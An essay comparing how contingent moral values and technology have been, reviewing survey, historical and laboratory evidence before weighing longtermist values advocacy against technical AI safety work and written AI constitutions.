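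Pakistan's growing emphasis on obedience doesn't fit a simple delay. Hong Kong's case is less clear. Its income per person was about the same as Canada's in both 2000 and 2020, and doubled in between. Acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Jackson and Medvedev take this as a sign that wealth can affect values differently in different regions. Inglehart could reply that older people in Hong Kong grew up poor, and that values depend on how secure people felt when they were young. The two places converged on another question. The share of people who named responsibility as an important quality in a child rose from 19% to 52% in Hong Kong and fell from 53% to 47% in Canada.

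### The same comparison for technology

The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn collected data on how 104 technologies spread through 161 countries over two centuries. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2017), Comin and Mestieri used the data on 25 of these technologies, from spinning machines to the internet, in 139 countries.

Comin and Mestieri plotted each technology's use over time in each country, measuring telephone use, for example, as the number of lines relative to national income. The curves had much the same shape everywhere, but they sat further to the right where a technology had arrived later and lower where people used it less once it had arrived. The researchers called the first difference the adoption lag and the second the intensity of use. The average lag across all countries was 130 years for spinning machines and 6 for the internet.

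Their fitted trends imply the following figures for technologies invented near the start and end of the period. Their Western group includes Japan.

| Year of invention | Lag in Western countries | Lag elsewhere | Intensity elsewhere, relative to the West |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1983 | 11 years | 14 years | 24% |

The difference in arrival times fell from 42 years to about 3. Comin (2016) calls this convergence dramatic and notes that mobile phones and the internet reached rich and poor countries within a very few years. But the gap in how much people used new technologies grew, even after Comin and Mestieri allowed for differences in income. How much it grew depends on their model, but it grew under every alternative they tried.

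Technology and values have both diverged across countries, if we measure how widely each is adopted. Jackson and Medvedev's results use each country's average answers to survey questions, which are comparable to the number of telephones it uses, not the date of its first telephone. Comparing these results with the shrinking lags in first use would repeat the mistake of comparing ideas in one domain with adoption in the other, and would wrongly suggest that technology converges while values diverge.

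The two studies also measure gaps differently, Comin and Mestieri as ratios and Jackson and Medvedev as differences. Acceptance of homosexuality in Hong Kong was 59% of the Canadian level in both 2000 and around 2020, so the ratio didn't change, although the difference grew by half. Acceptance of divorce in Pakistan was 22% of the Australian level in the first survey and 20% in the latest. Ratios mean less on an opinion scale than for telephones, but measured this way, technology has diverged more than these two attitudes. The answers about obedience diverged whether measured by ratios or by differences.

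A moral counterpart of the adoption lag would be the year a country first passed a certain law or had an organized movement for it. Comparing such dates fairly would require a list of norms chosen in advance, including ones that failed to spread. The technology data are biased because Comin and Mestieri needed technologies with records from many rich and poor countries, which excludes most technologies that people refused. Surveys have the opposite bias because they leave out some of the values on which people have converged most. For example, they seldom include a question about whether owning slaves is acceptable, because hardly anybody would say yes.

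### East and West Germans

Surveys of many countries can't easily show what causes what, because rich and poor countries differ in many other ways. The division of Germany comes closer to an experiment. In 1945 the positions of the Allied armies and bargaining between their governments determined which Germans would live under communism and which under capitalism. In 1990 the country reunited under the western system.

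Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, compared East and West Germans using a large household survey from 1997 and 2002. Respondents said whether the state or private organizations should be responsible for people's financial security in five situations, such as illness and unemployment. In 1997, East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than similar West Germans to say it was mostly or entirely the state's job. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* (2006) attributes about a third of the overall difference to communism having left the East poorer, which gave its people more to gain from government help.

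People who had spent longer under communism were more affected. The gap between East and West Germans was 3 to 11 points, depending on the question, among those born after 1975, and 21 to 49 points among those born by 1930. Between 1997 and 2002 the overall gap shrank by 2 to 7 points. About two-thirds of that change came from people changing their minds, and the rest from younger people replacing older ones. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that at that pace the gap would close 20 to 40 years after reunification.

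On four of the five questions, the gap between East and West Germans didn't shrink significantly further between 2002 and 2017. In 2017, 48% of East Germans and 35% of West Germans thought the state should be responsible for families' financial security. Even people born after reunification were more likely to favour state responsibility if their parents came from the East.

Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, object that the two populations were never properly comparable. The areas on either side of the later border already differed on many social and economic measures before the war, the war and the occupying armies affected them differently, and about a fifth of East Germans fled west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. If the people who left disliked state control more than those who stayed, East Germans would have favoured it more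 than West Germans even without any indoctrination.

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln had a good argument that migration wasn't the whole explanation, since a difference due only to who had left shouldn't shrink as individuals got used to the new system. Their argument looks weaker now that individuals have largely stopped changing. The pattern by age still suggests that communism had an effect, but some of the remaining gap may predate the border or result from migration.

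Reunification also allows a rare comparison of how values and technology changed after the same historical accident. In 1989 East Germany had about 11 telephone lines per 100 people, while West Germany had more than 40. Deutsche Telekom rebuilt the eastern network, and most of the gap had closed by the late 1990s. The gap in attitudes has lasted much longer. Both gaps depended on where the armies stopped, so telephone use was as contingent as opinions about the welfare state. But telephone use was far easier to change, partly because a company can install telephones for people who already want them.

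### The plough and women's work

Much older differences in farming may also have shaped values. In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup suggested that ideas about women's role depend partly on whether people's ancestors farmed with ploughs or hoes. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than digging with a hoe and is harder to combine with looking after small children, so where people used ploughs, men did more of the farming and women worked at home. People came to see this as natural, and kept thinking so after most of them had stopped farming.

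Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, tested this by combining records of how ethnic groups traditionally farmed with maps of where people speak each group's language. This gave them the share of each country's population whose ancestors had used the plough. They then compared countries, controlling for current income, climate, early political development and other factors.

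Female labour force participation was about 12 percentage points lower in a country where everybody's ancestors had used the plough than in one where nobody's had. The average rate was 51%. The share of firms with a female owner was about 15 points lower, and women's share of seats in parliament was about 5 points lower.

Societies that already wanted women at home may have been readier to adopt the plough. To check, Alesina and colleagues used the fact that ploughs are more useful for wheat, barley and rye than for sorghum and millet. Soil and climate determine which of these crops grow well in a place, whatever its people think about women. Places suited to wheat, barley and rye were more likely to have adopted the plough. When the researchers used only the differences in plough use predicted by crop suitability, they got results consistent with their main ones.

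They also looked at the children of immigrants in Europe and the United States, who had grown up under the same laws and in the same job markets. Those with plough-using ancestors still had less equal views about gender, and the women among them were less likely to work. This suggests that the difference comes partly from beliefs parents passed on, and not only from institutions. Ancestral plough use can't explain differences within western Europe, though, because nearly everyone's ancestors there used ploughs.

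### Mistaking geography for history

Morgan Kelly, an economist at University College Dublin, thinks many studies of this kind find effects that may not exist, because their observations are not independent. Suppose 150 countries belong to ten equal-sized regions, and the countries in each region are identical. A researcher who treats them as 150 separate cases has only ten, so her standard error is too small by a factor of about 3.9, the square root of 15. The t-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, usually needs to exceed about 2 for the effect to count as significant. If she calculates a t-statistic of 4, the correct value is about 1, which is too low to be significant.

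Real neighbours are only similar, but the effect can still be large. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, scattered 250 imaginary towns across a map and gave each one a "historical" value and a "modern" value. Both values varied smoothly across the map but were unrelated to each other. With a common method that ignores similarity between neighbours, 38% of the simulations gave a t-statistic above 2, and 8% above 4.

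They then re-examined the main result of 30 well-known studies, including the one on ploughs, adding controls for broad geographical patterns and using standard errors that allow for similarity across large areas. Only two of the 30 results remained significant at the 5% level, and two more at the 10% level. That is close to what chance alone would produce, since about three of 30 nonexistent effects should pass the 10% test. In a separate paper, *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly found that simple checks for geographical trends typically cut the effects by more than half.

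Region and distance from the equator alone explain 63% of the variation in plough use. Conley and Kelly controlled for both, then replaced the real plough data with random patterns that varied just as smoothly from place to place. About 9% of these random patterns predicted women's work today at least as strongly as the real data did. The theory that past plough use affects women's work today therefore seems plausible but unproven.

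Conley and Kelly stress that an insignificant result doesn't show there is no effect. Their strictest method often divides the world into just four large groups, so it would miss many real effects. They also tested only one main result from each study. The separate evidence from immigrants' children has a similar weakness, because immigrants from neighbouring countries share many things besides their ancestors' farming tools.

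The problem is extreme in the German study, which in one sense compares only two places. Thousands of interviews can measure precisely how much East and West Germans disagree, but whether communism is the reason depends on how alike the two places were before 1945, which is what Becker and colleagues dispute.

### Lasting differences with predictable causes

Even if all these effects are real, they are evidence that values persist, which doesn't mean that values are contingent. Suppose that ploughs did shape ideas about women for thousands of years. Soil and climate helped determine who used ploughs, so if history started again with the same geography, people in much the same places would probably end up ploughing and thinking that women belonged at home. Those ideas would then be persistent but not very contingent, and technology would have shaped them, as technological determinists expect.

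The German case is closer to the evidence MacAskill needs, because the cause was partly an accident. If the armies had met 100 miles further east, millions of people would have grown up under a different system and would probably have different views about the state today. But East and West Germans both support a large welfare state and differ only in how strongly, and the differences have already shrunk. They show that an accident can change values for decades, which is far short of showing that it can change them permanently.

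The differences Inglehart and Baker found between religious traditions have lasted longer and may have had equally accidental causes. They are harder to interpret because nobody assigned countries to religions as the Allies assigned Germans to zones, and because countries with the same religion are often neighbours.

The surveys have another limit that more countries and better statistics can't remove. Everybody who answered them lived in a world where industry had already spread from Europe, along with European laws, schools and ideas. A strong link between wealth and tolerance might mean that wealth makes people tolerant, or that the first countries to become rich happened to value tolerance and others learned it from them while learning how to become rich. To distinguish these explanations, we would need surveys from a world where somebody else had industrialized first.

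## Experiments that run the same small society many times

Researchers can set up the same small society many times. They randomly assign people to groups that start out alike and have no contact, then measure how different the groups become. This is the only evidence that actually replays something like Gould's tape. If the groups end up far apart, chance must be the reason, because nothing else distinguished them, whereas similar outcomes mean that chance events along the way didn't matter much.

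### Songs and wallpaper

The best-known study of this kind is the Music Lab, which Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) describe in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. On their website, 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest joined one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier members of that world had downloaded each song.

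The experiment measured a song's quality by how often people who saw no download counts chose it. In all eight worlds, hits were more popular and flops less popular than they were among those people. Which songs became hits also varied between worlds. The best songs seldom did badly and the worst seldom did very well, but almost any result was possible for the others. The gap between hits and flops and the variation between worlds were both larger in a second experiment, where the site listed songs in order of popularity.

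The worlds were still changing when the experiments stopped. Van de Rijt (2019) split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared both with the ranking by quality (*Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*). In the first experiment, the average correlation with quality rose from 0.63 in the earlier half to 0.78 in the later half, about what independent listeners would have produced. Much of the contingency in that experiment was therefore in how long good songs took to rise. In the second experiment, the average correlation rose only from 0.57 to 0.66, below the 0.75 that independent listeners would have produced, and in one world the correlation fell.

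Van de Rijt then ran a longer test, in which 5,068 people chose between pairs of options such as wallpapers, artworks or election candidates. In each of seven pairs, the option that people liked less when choosing independently started with a fake lead of about 93% to 7%, and it lost that lead every time. In another version, participants could choose only between options that two earlier participants had picked, and the less-liked option kept its majority in two of the seven pairs. People seem to correct a misleading early lead fairly well as long as they can see the alternative.

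### Which party believes what

Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) used the same design for politics in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*. They asked 4,581 American Democrats and Republicans whether they agreed with statements on 20 issues, such as robot lawyers, licensed jurors and a ban on cryptocurrencies. They picked issues on which few people had firm views. In eight of the ten worlds, participants saw which party had been more likely to agree so far.

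In the first of two experiments, the parties didn't differ significantly on any issue in the two worlds without this information. In the other eight they often did, but for 13 of the 20 statements, Democrats were the more favourable party in some worlds and Republicans in others. Between any two of these worlds, the chance that the parties had swapped places on an issue was 49%, about the same as a coin toss. The answers of the first ten people predicted the later division between the parties much better (a correlation of 0.67) than did the views of people who had answered without influence (0.18).

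The second experiment offered a $100 prize for predicting which party would support each statement. Participants first had to choose an explanation for their party's position, which seems to have made them think more about the statement and copy less. The uninfluenced views now predicted the outcome better than the first ten answers did (0.69 against 0.42).

These results are the most striking experimental evidence for moral contingency, but they concern which party holds a view, not whether society adopts it. If Democrats support robot lawyers in one world and Republicans support them in another, total support could be the same in both. The issues were also new, whereas slavery already had rich defenders and many arguments on each side when the abolitionists began. Macy and colleagues accept that deep religious and ideological commitments affect opinions on subjects like reproductive rights.

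### Making and breaking conventions

Songs differ in quality, but with some norms all that matters is that everyone follows the same one. Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, studied how people settle on such a norm when nobody is in charge. They showed everyone in a group the same picture of a face and had random pairs of players each type a name for it. Players gained 50 cents if their names matched and lost 25 cents if they didn't. Players didn't know the group's size and weren't rewarded for getting the whole group to agree.

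In groups of 24 where anyone could meet anyone else, everyone was using the same name by about round 22. Groups of 48 and 96 also reached agreement. But when each player had only four possible partners, several names survived, and the most popular one was used by an average of only a third of a 24-person group. Players always proposed more names than there were people in the group, so two groups that each reached perfect agreement would probably agree on different names, and convergence within one society is therefore no evidence that another would converge on the same thing.

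Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested how hard it is to overturn a convention of this kind. They let ten groups, with 194 participants in total, settle on a name, then added people instructed to always use a different one. This committed minority failed in the five groups where it was smaller than 25%, and on average only 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where it made up 25% to 31%, between 72% and 100% of the others switched. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more person than the minority that failed.

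In the researchers' model, the 25% figure depends on how many past encounters people remember, and it would be somewhat higher if people were attached to the old convention. The experiment can't show how likely a committed minority is to form, because the researchers supplied one. In Brown's account of abolition, the formation of such a minority was the least likely step.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeated both experiments with AI language models instead of people. The models also formed conventions that committed minorities could overturn. But groups of models chose some names far more often than others, even when individual models showed no initial preference, so an arbitrary choice can still be fairly predictable.

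### When an early lead lasts

*The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, 2024) uses two quantities to explain why the wallpapers recovered from a bad start when the political issues didn't. Suppose that people choose between A and B, and that they like B better.

- d is the difference between the shares choosing B and A when both are equally popular.
- M is the jump in A's chance of being chosen when it goes from just behind to just ahead.

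If M is larger than d, an early lead for A can last. Suppose 45% of newcomers choose A and 55% choose B when the two are level, so d is 0.10, and people notice only which option is ahead. If M is 0.20, taking the lead adds half of that, or 10 points, to A's 45%, so 55% of newcomers choose A and it stays ahead. If M is only 0.06, taking the lead raises A's share of newcomers to just 48%, so the lead disappears.

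Gelastopoulos and colleagues reanalysed three sets of experiments, in which M was larger than d for 28 questions. For 27 of those questions, the less-liked option ended up ahead in at least one group. Strong influence that grows gradually with popularity can also produce lock-in, as in Arthur's model.

Technology should be less contingent than values if rival tools differ more in how well they work than rival norms do (a larger d), or if people care less about which tool is already more common than about which norm is (a smaller M).

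### Towers, knots and virtual chemicals

Other experiments give people a task with a measurable result. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes how Caldwell and Millen asked groups of four to build towers out of spaghetti and modelling clay. The towers tended to get taller as newcomers gradually replaced the original members. In a similar study by Muthukrishna and colleagues, people passed on skills such as tying complex knots, and performance improved far more when newcomers could learn from five predecessors than from only one. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, participants don't have to understand why a design works, because copying the successful ones is enough.

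In these experiments, chains of strangers who had little in common except the task produced results that look like technological progress. Rising scores show that the groups improved, but not that their solutions were similar, since two groups can both build tall towers with different designs.

Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd (2016) showed that keeping people apart can even help a group make discoveries. *Collective minds* describes their experiment, in which groups of six tried to discover virtual chemical compounds at three levels of difficulty. Some groups worked together throughout, while others worked in three pairs that exchanged members twice. The groups that worked in pairs got further, probably because the pairs followed different lines of discovery and could later combine what they had found. People who all see the same early success may all pursue it and miss something better. Clancy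 likewise concludes that small-scale replays of technology show noticeable path dependence.

Some norms can also be scored by how well they work. In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* (Baum and Richerson 2025), groups of ten students played a game in which each could contribute to a common fund or keep their money and still benefit from what others gave. Players could pay to punish people who didn't contribute, but punishment worked only if enough of them joined in. Each group passed its experience to the next, either through written advice or because some members stayed on. Over these "generations", the groups learned to coordinate their punishment. Coordinated punishment is a social norm, but it improved through feedback much as the towers did.

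In *Cultural Evolution and Perpetuation of Arbitrary Communicative Conventions in Experimental Microsocieties*, Caldwell and Smith (2012) asked chains of people to communicate by drawing. Newcomers learned the existing signs, but experienced members of one chain couldn't understand the signs of another. The signs still got simpler over time. Presumably everyone was under the same pressure to draw quickly, but they were free to choose which signs to use.

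Such traditions don't always survive new members. In *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, Mohan and Biro (2026) took players who had developed an arbitrary ranking of colours with one partner and paired them with inexperienced players. The new pairs formed a convention faster but didn't reproduce the old ranking.

### Do groups with a score converge more?

If feedback makes technology less contingent, groups answering questions with right answers should diverge less than groups deciding matters of taste or politics. The reanalysis by Gelastopoulos and colleagues comes closest to testing this. The last column below gives the number of questions on which at least one group reversed the preference people had when choosing independently. For the political issues, a reversal means that the party less inclined to agree ended up agreeing more.

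| Kind of question | Questions | Groups per question | Questions with a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly taste | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| New political issues | 20 | 8 | 19 |
| Visual puzzles, art history and geometry | 30 | 10–15 of full length | 12 |

The political issues produced the most reversals, as the asymmetry predicts. But questions of taste produced no reversals, even though they have no right answers, so the lack of a right answer can't be the whole explanation.

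The comparison is also unfair in several ways. Macy and colleagues told participants which party was ahead but not by how much, so a small lead had as much influence as a large one. The other two experiments gave counts. The pairs in the taste experiment differed quite a lot in appeal, with d between about 0.19 and 0.38. Having more groups also gives a reversal more chances to happen.

A question with a right answer doesn't necessarily provide feedback, either. In the geometry questions, participants saw how many people had chosen each answer, but not whether those people were right. People copy much less when they can check for themselves. In Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, participants had to say which of three lines matched another after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. Van de Rijt points out that 37% of answers followed the actors when they were unanimous, but only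 9% did when one other person gave the right answer. A mistaken majority on such a question would soon shrink.

So groups probably converge on what works when they can see the results, but the experiments don't show that this is specific to technology. The groups that learned to punish had feedback about a norm. The groups looking for chemicals had feedback about a technology, yet what they found still depended on which paths they happened to explore. Nobody seems to have used the same method to measure how much groups diverge on both kinds of task.

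### What small societies leave out

Most of these experiments last minutes or weeks, so they can't show whether differences between the worlds are permanent or would slowly disappear. Macy and colleagues saw no sign that their worlds were converging, but accept that the worlds might have converged eventually. Participants also have little at stake. Someone who downloads a mediocre song loses very little, while a family that stopped binding its daughter's feet thought it was risking her future.

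The biggest omission from these experiments is competition between groups. A world where worse songs became popular didn't lose members to a world where better songs did, and no group could conquer another. Experiments on isolated groups therefore can't test MacAskill's argument from competition, and they may exaggerate how contingent both technology and norms are.

Other features of the experiments make outcomes look less contingent than they are in real societies. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets, which have advertising and critics, than it was on their website. Participants in each experiment also mostly shared a culture, so the groups could differ only through chance, not because they started with different religions or laws.

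### An experiment on both at once

A fairer test would give the same groups a technical problem and a moral one. Suppose 80 groups of 20 people each run an imaginary fishing village for a month. Every village chooses one of four fish traps and one of four rules for sharing the catch. Players get the same kind of information about their neighbours' choices of trap and rule. Other participants choose alone, to show which traps and rules people prefer without influence.

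The researchers would vary the feedback separately for each choice. In half the villages, players see how much each trap catches, and in the other half they don't. In half of each group, the sharing rule visibly affects how much the village produces, and in the rest it makes no difference. This gives four sets of 20 villages. The measure of convergence is the chance that two villages from the same set make the same choice. If a set divides evenly among the four options, that chance is 21%. If 18 villages choose one option and the other two choose a second, it is 81%.

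If rules converge as much as traps when players get equally good feedback on both, the asymmetry comes from a difference in feedback, and it should be small for norms whose effects are easy to see. If rules still vary more, something else about norms must make them more contingent, such as the need to do what one's neighbours do.

In a second stage, players could visit other villages and move to richer ones. If MacAskill is right, the best trap should spread to every village, while a sharing rule that doesn't affect the catch should spread only if the village that got rich happened to have it.

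## What the asymmetry would mean for values work and technical work on AI

If technologies arrive sooner or later whatever anyone does, but which values prevail depends on what people do, then someone who wants to change the distant future should apparently work on values. Several longtermists have argued this way for values work (efforts to change which values guide people, institutions or AI systems). The main alternative is technical AI safety work, research on making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend.

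### The case for spreading values

Brian Tomasik set out an early version of this argument in 2013 on his website, Reducing Suffering. He argued that creatures have to become more intelligent to survive, but that no similar pressure pushes them toward his particular values. Without advocates, his values would probably remain those of a tiny minority and might vanish.

Tomasik compared advocacy with preventing human extinction. Let P be the probability that humanity survives and settles space, and let U be the number of people, out of the N shaping the future, who share an advocate's values. If futures run on other values are worth nothing to the advocate, the expected value of the future is proportional to P × U/N, so raising P by 1% is exactly as good as raising U by 1%. Tomasik guessed that an organization spending millions of dollars would be lucky to make a 0.1% difference to survival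 but could plausibly increase the supporters of a rare value by 1% to 10%. Popular values don't have this advantage, because if 50 million people out of 500 million already agree, 50,000 converts add only 0.1% to U.

The weak point is the assumption that other futures are worth nothing. Suppose that 1% of people share the advocate's values, and that an organization could raise either P by 0.1% or U by 5%. Suppose also that a future run on the advocate's values is worth 1 and any other future is worth E. Advocacy then does about 45 times as much good as preventing extinction if E is 0.001, but only about half as much if E is 0.5. Values are equally easy to change in both cases, so the answer depends on significance, which is how much better the advocate's values would make the world.

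Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the think tank Sentience Institute, compared values work with AI safety in *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk* (2018). He worries that powerful beings in the far future will use huge numbers of weaker ones for labour, experiments or entertainment. An AI system that did exactly what its designers wanted wouldn't prevent this if the designers didn't care about the weaker beings. He also thinks self-interest will keep attracting people to technical safety work, since nobody wants to lose control of AI, whereas sentient software has no vote and no money.

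Anthis knew of only one organization, his own, that was committed to widening moral concern for the sake of the far future. But when he also counted leading farmed-animal charities, their combined budget in 2016 was about $7.5 million, slightly more than one estimate of $6.6 million for technical safety work. Values work therefore looked more or less neglected depending on what he counted, and both figures are now ten years old. He conceded that technical research is probably easier than changing society, and called this the best argument against his position.

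Neither Tomasik nor Anthis can have a lasting effect if values keep changing. Tomasik expected most values to disappear over time, but relied on some chance that people would find a way to preserve their goals. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, published by Forethought, MacAskill describes how that might happen. A dominant government could train an AI system to enforce a constitution, store copies of it in several places, and reload the original from time to time to check that later versions hadn't drifted. The government wouldn't need to secure permanent power all at once. Rulers who were safe for 10 years could use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity".

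MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the long-run future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. He also thinks preventing extinction may matter less than people assume, because another species or an alien civilization might eventually take our place. These are one philosopher's estimates, but if they are roughly right, values work has an unusually good chance of having lasting effects.

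### Christiano's objection

In *Against moral advocacy* (2013), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered it far-fetched that altruists could change society's long-term values, but his main objection to trying was that success wouldn't be particularly desirable. Baumann's *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* summarizes his reasoning as a claim that advocacy is often a zero-sum game, in which one group's campaign prompts others to campaign for the opposite and nothing changes overall. Christiano also had a practical reason, quoted in *Considerations for growing the pie*. He was glad to work on something most people consider good, because altruists depend heavily on other people's support.

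In an invented example of the problem, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and two groups with different values each expect to control half of the future if it does. Each group can either work on safety, which adds 4 percentage points to the chance of survival, or campaign, which shifts 5 percentage points of the future from the other group to itself. The table shows each group's expected share of the future, which is the chance of survival multiplied by the group's share if humanity survives.

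| | If the other group works on safety | If the other group campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Work on safety | 0.440 | 0.378 |
| Campaign | 0.462 | 0.400 |

Each group does better by campaigning, whatever the other does, so both campaign and each gets 0.400. If both had worked on safety, each would have got 0.440. If a campaign could move only 2 points instead of 5, each group would do better to work on safety. So the asymmetry gives each group an incentive to waste effort fighting over values, and the easier values are to change, the stronger that incentive is.

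Tomasik later added a note to his essay saying that he now disagreed with it to the extent that it encouraged this kind of behaviour, and that Christiano had helped change his mind. He still thinks people should welcome arguments and thought experiments that help them discover what they care about. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) recommends stronger institutions for reaching compromises, such as democracy and global governance.

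Baumann replies that values are rarely exact opposites, since nobody wants to minimize everyone's welfare. Anthis adds that people never tell him they like having a small moral circle. That may be partly because he is asking for sympathy, which requires no sacrifice. Farmers who would lose their livelihoods might well object to the changes that sympathy led to.

### Will people aim at the good?

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask how much advocacy is necessary. They note that very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, yet aircraft are common because engineers were trying to make things fly. Very good futures might be an equally small share of possible futures, but one could still be likely if enough people try to find out what is good and then pursue it.

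MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people's moral views will converge. People with different moral views agree today that health and wealth are good, but largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. With far more advanced technology, someone who wants the most intense pleasure and someone who wants people to get what they ask for would build very different worlds. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who start together and each walk 10 metres are still close, but after 100 miles a small difference in direction has put them far apart.

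They also don't think the spread of liberal values is much reason for optimism. It may have been a single wave, and other values could have spread instead. Or industrial economies may have favoured liberal values, in which case that pressure could disappear once AI does most of the work. This second possibility is a problem for both sides of the debate about contingency. Even if modernization theory is right about the last two centuries, the values it predicts might not survive a change in the conditions that produced them.

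MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in trade. If most people want a pleasant future of a familiar kind and a few want something stranger, the majority could take our galaxy and the minority could take the others, and each group might get nearly everything it wanted. Partly because of such arguments, MacAskill raised his estimate of how good the future will be, if we survive, from under 1% of the best possible to between 5% and 10%. If trade works, advocates need to persuade only a minority with some bargaining power, so they have less reason to try to win over the majority.

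### Contingent things can be hard to steer

The formula combines contingency with significance and persistence, but it does not measure how easily somebody can make a difference (tractability) or how many people are already trying (neglectedness). A value may depend on accidents that no reformer controls, such as Britain's loss of its American colonies in Brown's account of abolition.

An individual can have more influence on the less contingent of two outcomes. Suppose a value has an even chance of taking hold, and 1,000 campaigners together could raise that chance by one percentage point, which is a thousandth of a point each on average. Suppose also that a safety technique is 99% certain to arrive in time, and a dozen researchers could halve the 1% chance that it doesn't. Each researcher would then contribute about a twenty-fourth of a point on average, roughly 40 times as much as each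 campaigner.

Uncertainty about the future favours advocates in one respect. Baumann points out that people who work on a technology have to guess correctly which technologies will matter, whereas new altruists can work on whatever turns out to be important. He accepts that technical work may be more powerful when someone can find a well-targeted project, and is fairly agnostic about which is better overall. He suggests combining the two by influencing the values of the people who shape technology.

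### A method that arrives five years late

MacAskill thinks most inventions since the Industrial Revolution would have come within decades even without their inventors. A few decades hardly matter over a million years, so the simple version of the argument makes technical work look unimportant. But timing matters for AI safety work, because a safety method helps only if it is ready before the AI system that needs it.

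Suppose a team will find a method in 8 years, and without the team somebody else would find it in 13. If people then use the method for about a million years, the contingency of the team's discovery is 5/1,000,000.

Suppose that developers build an AI system so powerful that its goals become permanent, and that they are equally likely to do so at any moment in the next 20 years. If the method is ready by then, the system does what its developers intend for a million years; otherwise, no later discovery can help. With the team, the method is ready in time if the system is built in the last 12 of the 20 years, which has a probability of 60%. Without the team, it must be built in the last 7, which has a probability of 35%. The system is therefore expected to do what its developers intend for 600,000 years with the team and 350,000 without it. Contingency is the difference between these durations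 divided by the first, which gives (600,000 − 350,000)/600,000, or 0.42.

| When lock-in happens | Ready with the team | Ready without it | Contingency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 100% | 0.000005 |
| At some point in the next 1,000 years | 99.2% | 98.7% | 0.005 |
| At some point in the next 100 years | 92% | 87% | 0.05 |
| At some point in the next 20 years | 60% | 35% | 0.42 |

The delay is five years in every row. If lock-in happens during those five years, the method arrives too late to affect the outcome, so contingency in timing becomes contingency in outcome. In the same way, a campaign that brings concern for sentient software forward by five years can change the outcome if lock-in would otherwise have come first.

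Using the asymmetry to rank values work above technical work has a serious problem. The argument depends on lock-in, because without it a change in values may not last. But if lock-in comes soon, it also makes technical delays permanent, and then it no longer matters much how contingent technology was over the past few thousand years. Somebody choosing between the two kinds of work would do better to ask which necessary things are likely to come too late for lock-in.

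The example assumes that the team speeds up safety without speeding up AI. If its discoveries also brought lock-in forward by five years, it would have achieved nothing. Anthis names this kind of risk as the main way technical work could backfire. Developers also have commercial reasons to make AI systems follow instructions, so they will probably find some methods in time without help from altruists. If a company would have found the method six months later without the team, the team's contingency in the 20-year case falls from 0.42 to about 0.04. The methods most likely to be late are presumably those that matter only in rare emergencies or only for systems more powerful than any now on sale.

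### Principles written for AI models

Anthis treated widening moral concern and technical safety as distinct causes, because persuading people to care about animals would do little to make an AI system follow its designers' intentions. The line is harder to draw now that AI companies write down the values they want their models to have. In January 2026 Anthropic published such a document for its Claude models. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses it to produce artificial training data and to rank the model's responses. The document relies mostly on principles, with a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping with biological weapons. Mor, Abend and colleagues note in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's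 new constitution in latest article* that the 84-page document addresses Claude itself and explains the reasons behind the values. OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec.

Deciding what goes into a document like this is values work, and getting a model to act on it is technical safety work. Each achieves little without the other. Suppose there is a 50% chance that developers choose good principles and a 20% chance that their methods make a powerful model follow them. If these chances are independent, the chance of both is 10%. Adding five percentage points to the chance that the methods work would raise that to 12.5%, while adding five to the chance that the principles are good would raise it only to 11%. If the two starting figures were swapped, improving the principles would help more. This calculation doesn't depend on whether values have been more contingent than technology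 in the past.

Technical success can also do harm if the principles are bad. MacAskill's method for making a constitution permanent starts with building an AI system that reliably enforces it, and a dictator could use the same method. Technical progress therefore makes it more important who chooses the principles.

In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) consider work on AI character among the most valuable anyone can do. They compare AI companies to a recruiter who picks humanity's entire future workforce. In one of their scenarios, a general planning a coup tells an AI system to build a regiment loyal only to him. A system trained to obey the law, but with no rule against creating systems that break it, complies, while a system with a different character refuses and reports him.

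The main objection is that companies may have little choice about the character of their models. Customers want helpful models, armies want models that will fight, and a company that ignores them will lose business to competitors. Users can also rewrite instructions or retrain a model to get around its principles. If these pressures are strong enough, the character of AI systems will be no more contingent than the development of the steam engine.

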